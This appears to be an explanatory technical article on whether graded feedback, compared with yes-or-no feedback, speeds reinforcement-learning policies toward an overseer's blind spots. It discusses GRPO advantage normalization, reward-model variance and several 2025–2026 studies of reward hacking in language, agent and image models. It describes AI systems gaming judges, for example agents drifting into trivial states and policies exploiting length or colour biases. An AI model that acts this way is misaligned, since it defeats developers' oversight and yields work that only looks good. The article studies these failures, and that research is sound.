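# Whether smoother feedback from an overseer teaches AI systems to find the overseer's weaknesses

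## The argument and the terms it depends on

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting its parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, a language model might write several answers to a question for an evaluator to rate. In chess, the rules determine the score. Essays, photographs and software repairs have no such rules, so developers rely on an overseer, which can be a person, a program, a language model or a reward model, to evaluate the outputs. A reward model is a model that developers train on human or AI judgments to predict how good an output is. A judge is an overseer that is itself a model and returns a verdict or score. The policy is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

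Some of a judge's mistakes are systematic. A blind spot is a class of bad outputs that the judge rates as good. An exploit is an output that earns reward through a blind spot, or a tendency to produce such outputs. Training against a judge with blind spots can lead to reward hacking, where the judge's scores rise while the quality of the work stays the same or falls.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a formal definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. Let $R$ be the reward that training uses and $R^*$ the reward the developer actually cares about, and let $J(\pi)$ and $J^*(\pi)$ be the averages of the two when policy $\pi$ produces the outputs. The pair $(R, R^*)$ is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

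$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the measured reward and lowers the true one. This definition does not depend on the number of score levels, so a judge that answers only yes or no can be one half of a hackable pair, just as a judge that rates from 0 to 10 can.

The form of the feedback may affect how quickly a policy finds the overseer's blind spots, or whether it finds them at all. On one view, the form matters a great deal, and smoother feedback is more dangerous.

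1. The judge has blind spots.
2. A graded reward, which has many levels (a 0 to 10 rating, say, or a probability), ranks outputs against each other even when all of them fail.
3. The ranking partly reflects the judge's errors. Among answers that are all wrong, the one closest to a blind spot may get a slightly better rating.
4. Training follows the ranking. Small rewarded changes add up, and the policy moves toward the blind spot.
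5. A yes-or-no reward has one value for accepted outputs and one for rejected outputs. It removes the ranking among failures, and with it much of the signal from which the policy could have learned the task.

If all five hold, a developer has to choose between feedback that teaches the system both the task and the judge's weaknesses and feedback that teaches it little about either.

Few people would dispute that judges have blind spots, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise, and in particular on the word "partly". A judge that ranks a proof with one wrong step above a proof with no right steps is also ranking two failures, but a policy that follows this ranking gets closer to a correct proof. The judge's errors must also be consistent to do the damage the argument predicts. Errors that favor the same feature every time, such as length, a confident tone or a dark background,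 push the policy in one direction. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of prompts, because a feature that gains by luck on one prompt loses on another.

The fifth premise also has a gap. Yes-or-no feedback removes the ranking among outputs the judge rejects, but it still gives a bad output that the judge accepts the same reward as a correct one. The argument is therefore about how a policy gets to a blind spot. Yes-or-no feedback doesn't protect a developer whose policy already lands in one occasionally.

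### Three properties that "smooth" runs together

People who call feedback smooth may have any of three properties in mind, and the argument works differently for each.

The property that the premises above refer to is the number of levels in the overseer's feedback. A rating from 0 to 10 has eleven levels, while a bare verdict has two. More levels let the overseer rank failures more finely.

Density is how many parts of an output receive their own reward. A dense reward scores each step of a calculation or each action of an agent, while a sparse reward scores only the finished product. A dense reward gives the judge more places to err, and it lets a policy collect reward without finishing the task. It can have any number of levels. For example, a judge that marks each of twenty reasoning steps right or wrong gives a dense reward with two levels at each step. If the developer adds the twenty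 marks together, they become a graded reward with twenty-one levels.

A reward is differentiable if the developer can compute its derivative with respect to the output and pass that derivative back into the policy. A neural network that scores images usually provides such a reward, because the developer can compute how much the score would change if any given pixel became slightly brighter. A human rater does not, however fine the rating scale. Any useful differentiable reward has many levels, since a function with only two values has a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists. But having many levels does not make a reward differentiable, and most graded rewards for language models reach the policy as plain numbers without a derivative.

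### What the training formula uses

The talk of a "gradient toward the blind spot" suggests that training follows the slope of the judge's score. For most reinforcement learning this is untrue. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The average reward on the prompt is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

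The parameters appear in the probabilities and nowhere else, because the judge's rating of a given output is the same number whatever the policy's parameters are. Differentiating therefore gives $\sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, this equals

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

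This is the policy gradient. The training program estimates it by sampling outputs from the policy, obtaining a reward for each, and raising the probability of each output in proportion to its reward. (In practice it first subtracts an average from the rewards, so that below-average outputs become less likely.) The reward only weights each sampled output. No derivative of $r$ appears, so the overseer could be a person pressing a button. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a derivation for image generators with the same structure, in which the derivative is taken of the policy's probabilities and the reward only multiplies it.

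Training through a differentiable reward works in another way. Suppose the policy turns random noise $z$ into an image $y = g_\theta(x, z)$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x, y) = \frac{\partial r}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial g_\theta}{\partial \theta},$$

and the first factor comes from inside the judge. It covers every small change to the image, including changes that the policy has never made. If a faint texture would raise the score by mistake, the derivative points to the texture before any sampled image contains it.

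The phrase is literal for differentiable rewards, which some developers use to train image generators. For all other rewards, it is shorthand for a path of small changes. The policy must produce each change by chance, and the judge must then rate it a little higher. If an exploit needs three unusual features together and the judge gives no extra credit for only one or two, the path has a gap, and a graded reward guides the policy toward the exploit no better than a yes-or-no reward does.

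### Eight wrong answers

The numbers are easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers, and the program compares each reward with the rest of the group. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. The advantage takes the place of the raw reward in the policy gradient: it sets the direction and the size of the update. Implementations differ in two details. Most add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, the result depends on the convention for the standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), for example, averages the squared deviations over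 all $n$ answers. The figures below divide by $n-1$, which makes the advantages slightly smaller.

If the policy solves a hard mathematics problem 1% of the time, the chance that all eight answers in a group are wrong is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. An accurate yes-or-no reward then gives all eight a 0, so every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

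A judge rating the same eight wrong answers from 0 to 10 might give them 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2. The mean is 2.25. The squared deviations sum to 1.5, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.5/7} \approx 0.46$. Each answer with a 3 gets an advantage of $0.75/0.46 \approx 1.6$ (1.73 under the convention in *Klear-Reasoner*), and each answer with a 2 gets about −0.5. The policy becomes more likely to write answers like the two that scored 3. Their advantage is the same whether they scored higher because they set up the equation correctly before going wrong or only because they were longer or sounded more confident.

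Two correct answers would also have earned an advantage of 1.6 under a yes-or-no reward. Dividing by the standard deviation erases the difference between a large gap in quality and a trivial one, as the groups in the following table show. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a rating of 3 out of 10 appears as 0.3.

| Rewards in a group of eight | Advantage of the top-rated answers | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
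|---|---|---|
| eight at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one at 1, seven at 0 | 2.47 | 0.875 |
| two at 1, six at 0 | 1.62 | 0.75 |
| two at 0.3, six at 0.2 | 1.62 | 0.075 |
| two at 0.201, six at 0.200 | 1.62 | 0.00075 |

In the last row, a difference of 0.001, which could easily be noise in the judge, produces as large an update as two real successes would.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that a normalized advantage can never exceed $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$ in a group of $K$ answers, which is 2.47 for eight. An answer reaches this maximum when it is the only one the judge accepts. If the judge accepted it by mistake, the exploit receives the largest update possible for a group of that size. Suppose the policy gives a correct answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer that the judge accepts another 1% of the time. A yes-or-no reward then reinforces the two equally.

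### How much of the problem is the division

*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, argues that the division keeps the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse. But the division can also make the argument about smooth feedback look correct for a reason that has little to do with graded rewards themselves.

The most direct evidence comes from Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*. Yu trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty of up to 0.3 that grew with length. Among wrong answers, the shortest therefore scored best. The model began at about 72% correct. After 40 training steps with ordinary GRPO, it averaged 8% over four runs, and its answers had shrunk to a few tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). When Yu kept the same reward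 but ignored every group whose answers were all right or all wrong, accuracy ended at 75%. Cutting the maximum penalty to 0.1 did not prevent the collapse, but removing the division by the standard deviation did. Without that division, the model finished at 72%, and a larger model on harder problems, which had fallen to zero under ordinary GRPO, rose to 67.5%. The runs without the division are single runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between zero and 67.5% is unlikely to be due to chance.

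Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gives the algebra behind this. Suppose every attempt in a group fails, so that all share the same task reward $C$ and differ only in a small extra reward, $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the extra. Subtracting the mean removes $C$. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is $\lambda \sigma_s$, removes $\lambda$:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda (s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}.$$

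Making the extra reward ten times smaller changes nothing, because dividing by the spread cancels the change, until the reward is so small that other terms, such as a penalty for invalid actions, dominate the spread. Wang tested this on language-model agents that did tasks in a simulated household and earned a small dense reward for predicting what they would observe next. At $\lambda$ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and task success ended at 1% or below each time. Advantages could be this large because the training program compared up to 200 individual steps from four attempts at a task, rather than the four whole attempts, which raised the maximum possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14. In the collapsed runs, agents drifted into situations where prediction was trivially easy and stopped doing the tasks. Removing only the division restored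 success to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

The length penalty and the prediction score are both simple rules that worked as written, so neither experiment involves a judge with a blind spot. The experiments do establish the mechanical part of the argument, that small differences among failures can take over training. They also show that the outcome depends on what those differences favor. Accuracy held up in single runs when Yu reversed the length term, so that the longest wrong answer scored best, or rewarded wrong answers for correct formatting. A longer reply still contains an answer, which a one-token reply cannot.

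In these papers, the evidence about an actual judge comes from Wang and colleagues' work on image generators. Reward models tend to give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, and the update grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores. Wang and colleagues call the result "illusory advantage". With one reward model as judge, scores rose steadily while the images became unnaturally dark; with another, colors became oversaturated. In their proposed remedy, a judge compares the images in pairs, and each image's share of wins becomes its reward. They report much less reward hacking with this method. In a group of eight images, the share of wins can take eight values, so the reward is still graded, but the scores are more spread out. This counts somewhat against the view that the number of levels causes the problem. However,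 the remedy also replaces the judge, so the improvement could come from either the wider spread of scores or the new judge.

### Who has claimed what

The worry about judges is much older than GRPO, and its best-known statements in writing on AI alignment are narrower than the argument above.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against designing agents whose goal is to maximize a grader's output. Such an agent has a strong incentive to look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner doubts that anyone will build a grader that withstands the search. He based this on the optimizer's curse. If an agent considers $n$ options and picks the one with the highest evaluation, then the larger $n$ is, the more strongly the choice favors options that the grader has overrated. This can happen without a slope or any training. Turner also considered capping the grader's score at 1 and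 expected that many bad plans would still reach the cap, which is close to saying that coarse scores do not help. He limited his criticism to what a finished agent is trying to do, and wrote that it did not cover using a grader to train an agent that cares about the task itself. His essay therefore supports the first premise and suggests a route to exploits that smoothness does not affect.

Paul Christiano's work on reward engineering, from 2016 onward, asks how an overseer should assign rewards in training so that an agent that learns to earn them also behaves well. He lists actions that exploit the overseer's biases or blind spots among the ways this can fail, and he hopes to rely on an overseer that is smarter than the agent and can see how the agent arrived at its action. In discussion of these posts, a reader objected that the agent need not be planning anything. Training may reinforce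 a line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation, and in that case there is no intention for the overseer to detect. The fourth premise requires only this process.

Christiano leans toward giving an agent more guidance when feedback is sparse. He observes that nearly every string of characters is equally bad as an email, so an agent may need partial credit to get started. He would treat partial credit as a temporary hint and phase it out in favor of the real reward. He also notes that when an overseer rates two similar actions separately, noise can obscure the difference between the ratings, and he recommends comparing the actions directly. Wang and colleagues later met the same problem in image generators and used much the same remedy. Christiano does not claim here that graded rewards cause more exploitation than verdicts do.

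The idea of a path appears in a forum discussion of *Consent-Based RL*. The post proposes that an earlier, frozen copy of a language model approve each episode before the newer copy trains on it. One commenter doubts that a delivery robot could learn to game such a judge. The robot might in principle write a persuasive argument on the sidewalk, "but there's no curriculum to get there", or, in evolutionary terms, no variation for selection to act on. The same commenter thinks a language model is far better placed to game the judge, since it already produces persuasive text. This claim concerns the range of a policy's outputs, so it would hold whether the judge gave two levels of feedback or two hundred. Another commenter describes the proposal as a yes-or-no judge with an infinitely bad "no", and observes that it still trains the model to care about looking good to the judge.

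None of these writers says that smoother feedback makes exploitation worse. That claim combines Turner's distrust of graders with the commenter's idea of a curriculum, and adds the assumption that graded scores supply the curriculum.

### What would count as evidence

A fair test keeps the judge, the prompts and the starting policy fixed and changes only the form of the reward, for example by rounding every rating to an acceptance or a rejection. Asking the judge a new yes-or-no question is less controlled, because the new question may alter the judge's errors. The test also requires a gold measure, a more trusted check of quality that the developer withholds from training and uses to see whether higher reward reflects better quality. Over-optimization occurs when further optimization raises the judge's score while the gold measure stalls or falls.

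These observations would support the argument:

- Graded rewards lead to over-optimization, and the same ratings rounded to yes or no do not, although the policy learns a comparable amount of the task.
- Early versions of the policy show weak forms of the later exploit, and the judge rated each stage slightly above the one before.
- Training through the judge's derivative reaches exploits that sampling against the same judge does not reach with similar effort.

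Several others would count against it:

- Policies trained on yes-or-no rewards develop exploits just as readily, starting from bad outputs that the judge accepts. The figure to watch here is the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs of a given kind that the judge accepts.
- Best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest, turns up the same exploits with no training at all.
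- The exploits disappear when the developer keeps the graded reward and removes the division by the standard deviation, or substitutes a more accurate judge.
- Graded rewards raise the gold measure further than verdicts do, and it stays up.

Differences in how much the policies have changed complicate nearly every comparison of this kind. A reward that produces no update in 92% of groups leaves the policy close to where it started, so the policy has had little opportunity to exploit anything. Comparing two runs after the same number of training steps therefore makes the yes-or-no reward look harder to exploit than it is. It is fairer to compare them at the same gold measure or the same KL divergence, which measures how far a trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy.

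## Retrieval and computer-use agents: when yes-or-no rewards leave nothing to learn from

How much a yes-or-no reward starves learning, as the fifth premise predicts, depends in GRPO on how often a group ties, with the same verdict for every output and so no update. If the judge accepts each output with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of $G$ outputs ties is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

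The first term covers groups in which every attempt succeeds, and the second covers groups in which every attempt fails, like the eight wrong answers above. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time therefore learns as rarely as one that succeeds 1% of the time.

### Rewriting search queries

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured how often groups tie in a retrieval task. They trained a small language model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. A fixed search system retrieved passages for each query, and the rewrite succeeded if a passage containing the answer appeared near the top of the results. They ran the experiments on Natural Questions, a public set of general questions with known answers, though as researchers at the investment company Vanguard they had financial documents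 in mind, where only an expert can tell whether a rewrite is good.

Before any training, Bansal and colleagues sampled eight rewrites of each question, ran the searches once, and applied several rewards to the same retrieved passages. A group of eight rewrites gives a usable update only if their rewards differ. This happened in 6.5% of groups with a yes-or-no reward for a hit, and in 41.4% with a finer retrieval reward. The finer reward depends on how many passages containing the answer the search returns and how high they rank, and it shrinks if the rewrite drops the question's key words or is malformed. Bansal and colleagues call it dense, although it gives each whole rewrite a single score and differs from the hit reward in having more levels.

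The usable share measures only whether the rewards differ, which Bansal and colleagues distinguish from whether the update helps. The table gives the share of questions for which the search found an answer in the top three and top ten results.

| Method | Usable groups | Answer in top 3 | Answer in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Rewriting by prompting, no training | – | 67.9% | 80.6% |
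| Yes-or-no hit reward | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Reward with a few recall bands | 17.5% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Dense retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Dense retrieval reward plus expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

Training on the hit reward produced almost the same results as prompting alone, as expected from the fifth premise. The dense retrieval reward did better than the hit reward, but the rewritten questions only matched the originals in the top three results and did worse in the top ten.

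The figures for the dense retrieval reward are also inconsistent. Bansal and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank of 0.6296 for the top three results and 0.6146 for the top ten with the same trained policy. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the first relevant result, so on the usual definition it cannot fall when more results count, and at least one number must be wrong. If the top-three figure is wrong, this policy did worse than the original question at both depths, so the conclusion that the reward failed to improve retrieval holds either way.

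Retrieval improved when the researchers added expert criteria to the reward. Experts graded 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric that checks whether a query keeps the user's intent, names the key entities, is specific, and is well formed. During training, a language model scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each of these four criteria. The share of usable groups rose only from 41.4% to about 44%, so the improvement came more from what the reward measured than from how often it varied. Giving the rubric 15%, 30% or 45% of the total weight made little difference.

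The rubric also made policies less dependent on one search cutoff. A policy trained on the retrieval reward for the top ten results found an answer in the top three for 69.0% of questions, three percentage points lower than searching with the original question. Policies trained for the top ten with the rubric stayed above 73.5% on the same measure. Policies can learn to exploit rubrics too, but two language-model judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric, averaging 0.755 compared with 0.743 for the retrieval-only reward. These are single runs, and the differences are small.

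Two details weaken the comparison with the yes-or-no reward. Bansal and colleagues replaced tied groups with fresh ones in the graded-reward runs but not in the yes-or-no runs, because replacement would have hidden the stall they wanted to show. The recall figures therefore compare a graded reward with a standard remedy for ties to a yes-or-no reward without it. Most of the ties also seem to come from easy questions. The researchers report that all eight rewrites failed in 18.34% of groups. If this figure and the 6.5% describe the same sample, all eight succeeded in about 75%. A stricter cutoff for success would probably have produced both successes and failures in many of these groups while keeping the reward yes-or-no.

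### One judge, three forms of reward

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a judge for such agents and trained the same agent on three forms of the judge's feedback. The agent worked on presentation-editing tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark with programs that check whether each task is done. These programs supplied the test results and are a reasonable gold measure, although the researchers had also used verdicts from the same programs to calibrate the judge's scores before training.

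The agent succeeded on 35.94% of test tasks when trained with a yes-or-no reward, 33.62% with a continuous score, and 38.84% with a continuous score plus a term for the quality of individual steps. An agent trained directly on the programs' verdicts succeeded on 30.43%.

The agent still learned from the yes-or-no reward, and did slightly better with it than with the plain continuous score. But Wan and colleagues put the standard deviation between repeated runs at about 2.0 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The 2.3-point gap between the yes-or-no and continuous rewards is smaller than that, and the 2.9-point advantage of the version with steps over the yes-or-no reward is about the same size, so both differences could be noise. The ablation covers only one model in one application.

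The agent's success rate may explain why yes-or-no rewards worked here. During training on those rewards, it completed about 21% of its tasks according to OSWorld's programs. If the judge agreed with the programs and all tasks were equally hard, all eight attempts would receive the same reward in only 15% of groups. Tasks do differ in difficulty, which raises that share, but the agent was far from failing every attempt in nearly every group.

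For the step term, the judge classifies each step, but the training program averages the step scores into the single reward for the attempt, so all steps in an attempt receive the same advantage. When Wan and colleagues gave each step its own reward instead, success fell by 10.0 points in one of six settings, rose by 10.3 in another, and showed no consistent gain overall.

They also compared the judge's pass rate with that of OSWorld's programs during training, using a different agent and three kinds of software. A rise in the judge's pass rate that the programs do not confirm suggests that the agent is learning to exploit the judge. This unconfirmed rise was 4.2 points with SeekJudge's graded reward, compared with 25.0 for CUAJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis, which both return yes-or-no verdicts. The judges differ in much more than the form of their feedback, so the comparison cannot isolate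 the effect of that form, but it does show that apparent exploitation can be large with a yes-or-no reward. The programs make mistakes too. In a separate check of 71 disputed cases from another benchmark, a human reviewer agreed with a model judge over the rules in 48.

### Why a reward needs to vary

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theory of how the spread of rewards affects learning. They distinguish two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of output pairs that it ranks in the right order. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the outputs the current policy is likely to produce:

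$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy usually writes. The variance of the reward is then almost zero, and so is the policy gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives are small as well, so the gradient does not grow quickly once training starts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward.

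They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each possible output, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast. This can happen when the inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than all the others, even if it ranks those others wrongly.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They compressed its scores without changing their order, which lowered the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. They then trained a language model on the compressed scores and, in separate runs, on five ordinary reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The true reward rose more slowly under the compressed scores than under the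 less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, it rose faster under one of those models than when the language model was trained on the true reward directly.

This early advantage did not last. With longer training on an inaccurate model, the true reward leveled off sooner and could decline through reward hacking. The more accurate models also typically reached a given level of true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. More variance speeds up training toward whatever the reward model scores highly, even where those scores are wrong. In a comparison of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

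A yes-or-no reward has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of outputs the judge accepts. The variance is largest when the judge accepts half the outputs and approaches zero when it accepts almost none or almost all. No graded reward between 0 and 1 with the same average can have a higher variance, because moving scores to the ends of the scale spreads them further. So the theory favors graded rewards only where the yes-or-no verdict is nearly always the same.

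Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model can separate one policy's outputs well and barely separate another's, so a test that is too hard for a weak model may suit a stronger one. Their main experiments used a method that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO does, which undoes much of the kind of shrinking in reward differences that they studied, but it cannot help when the rewards are exactly equal.

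### Restoring the signal while keeping the verdict

A developer can reduce the number of ties without asking the judge for a finer score. The table shows the chance that a group contains both an accepted and a rejected output. This chance is the same at 99%, 95% and 90% acceptance as at 1%, 5% and 10%.

| Share of outputs the judge accepts | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
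| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Choosing prompts of middling difficulty moves training toward the bottom row. It adds little overhead, but the policy gets no practice on problems it cannot yet solve. It can also favor problems that the judge grades wrongly, because developers usually measure difficulty by how often the judge accepts an answer. Suppose the policy never solves a problem, but the judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers. About 94% of groups of eight would then have mixed verdicts, so the problem would look ideal for training, while one that the policy really solves 1% of the time would look too hard. A developer can avoid this by estimating difficulty with a more trusted check.

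DAPO, a widely used training recipe, discards tied groups and samples replacements so that every group in a training batch produces an update. As Verma recounts in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), its developers reported that it beat an earlier DeepSeek model on competition mathematics in half the training steps, though DAPO also changed other parts of the training. With a yes-or-no reward, discarding ties adds no new errors, since a tied group would have produced no update anyway. But it makes mistakenly accepted answers a larger share of what the policy learns from on prompts it cannot solve. When the reward also includes graded extras, discarding groups whose answers all received the same verdict can be protective, and doing so was one of the changes that prevented the collapse in Yu's length-penalty experiment.

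Larger groups make it possible to learn from the hard problems that filtering leaves out, but computation grows in proportion to group size. At a 1% success rate, even a group of 64 attempts is usable less than half the time. Larger groups also find rare false acceptances as efficiently as rare successes. The largest possible advantage grows from 2.47 in a group of eight to 7.9 in a group of 64, so a single wrong answer that the judge accepts is reinforced more strongly.

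Changing the update rule can help a model learn more from the mixed groups that do occur. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, shows that when each prompt has one correct answer, GRPO's weight on a prompt is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer, so the weight shrinks toward zero on hard prompts. Kaddour's method first computes a target distribution over the sampled outputs and then fits the policy to it. At $p = 0.1$ its weight is 0.73, against 0.33 for GRPO. On a toy task that rewarded a small network only for perfectly reversing a sequence of ten symbols, the error rate was 7.4%, against 50.4% for GRPO. A tied group still gives no signal, and because the toy task has an exact checker, the experiment doesn't test how the method behaves when the rare accepted output is a false positive.

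All of these remedies take the verdict as given. They recover signal from it, and where the verdict is wrong they reinforce the mistake.

### Ranking only within the verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, add a graded score but limit what it can change. In their method, HERO, a rule-based checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, and a reward model then ranks the accepted answers among themselves and the rejected answers among themselves. If $u$ is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest answer in a set to 1 for the highest, the reward is

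$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer,} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts it.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model cannot raise a rejected answer above an accepted one. A simple weighted sum, like the one Bansal and colleagues used, does not guarantee this. When their rubric has 45% of the weight, a query that satisfies every criterion but retrieves no answer scores 0.45. A query that retrieves only one passage containing the answer, ranked first, can score lower if it does poorly on the rubric.

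Tao and colleagues had good reason to limit the reward model. They tested three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically. The checkers accepted at most 1.6% of the wrong answers, but they recognized only 10 to 68% of the correct ones, mostly because of formatting. At its most lenient threshold, the reward model recognized 92% of the correct answers but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones. At its strictest, it recognized 62% of the correct answers and accepted 18% of the wrong ones.

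They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with easily checked answers and, separately, on problems with hard-to-check answers. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Easy training: easy tests | Easy training: hard tests | Hard training: easy tests | Hard training: hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
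| Yes-or-no checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

When the checker could read the answers, training on its verdicts helped more than training on the reward model's graded scores. When the checker often could not read them, training on its verdicts left accuracy on the easy tests slightly below where it started, while training on the reward model's scores alone raised it by about seven points. Training on those scores did not lead to collapse in either setting, despite their high false-positive rate. HERO did best throughout, and most of its gain on easy training remained when Tao and colleagues removed a second component that gave more weight to some prompts.

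HERO's protection has a gap when the checker rejects every answer in a group, which is where we should expect the most trouble if the argument about smooth feedback is right. The update then comes only from the reward model's ranking. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of $\alpha$ cancels, as the size of the prediction reward did in Wang's experiments. HERO's prompt weights would cancel in the same way, yet Tao and colleagues report a benefit from them, so their training program may not divide by the standard deviation. If it doesn't, a small $\alpha$ does limit the damage.

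Even so, ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. It raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check ones. This is direct evidence that an imperfect judge's ranking of failures can contain useful information about the task. However, some of those failures were probably correct answers that the checker could not parse, so part of the gain may have come from correcting the checker's mistakes rather than rewarding partial progress.

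## Image generators trained through a differentiable scorer

In the experiments on search queries, software agents and mathematics, the policy received the judge's score only as a number. Some image generators also learn from the score's derivative, so if smoother feedback makes exploitation worse anywhere, it should do so here.

### From the score back to the weights

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public model that turns text prompts into images, and used 50 steps per image. Let $x_t$ be the noisy image with $t$ steps to go, $c$ the prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ a neural network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. One step computes

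$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\, \hat x_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t),$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the current guess at the finished image, and $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are preset amounts of signal and noise. Each operation has a derivative, so the finished image is a differentiable function of the network's weights. Clark and colleagues call their training method DRaFT. One round works as follows.

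1. The program draws a prompt and some random noise, and the generator turns them into an image.
2. A neural network scores the image, for instance for beauty.
3. The program differentiates the scorer to find how the score would change with each pixel value.
4. It carries these derivatives back through one or more denoising steps to the generator's weights.
5. It moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score.

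To save memory, Clark and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They also found that training worked better when they carried the derivative back through only the last part of the image-generation process. They measured this with HPSv2, a scorer trained on human choices between pairs of images. The model averaged 0.270 before this training. Carrying the derivative through all 50 steps raised the average to 0.303, while carrying it through only the last step raised it to 0.347. Over many steps, the derivatives became so large that training suffered.

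Two other methods from 2023 also use the scorer's derivative. AlignProp, from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, likewise passes the derivative back through the denoising steps. ReFL stops at a random step near the end of denoising, scores the model's prediction of the finished image, $\hat x_0$, and differentiates through that one prediction.

DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in the same year, needs only the score. It adds random noise at every denoising step, so that each step has a probability, and then applies the policy gradient to the whole sequence:

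$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \,\Big].$$

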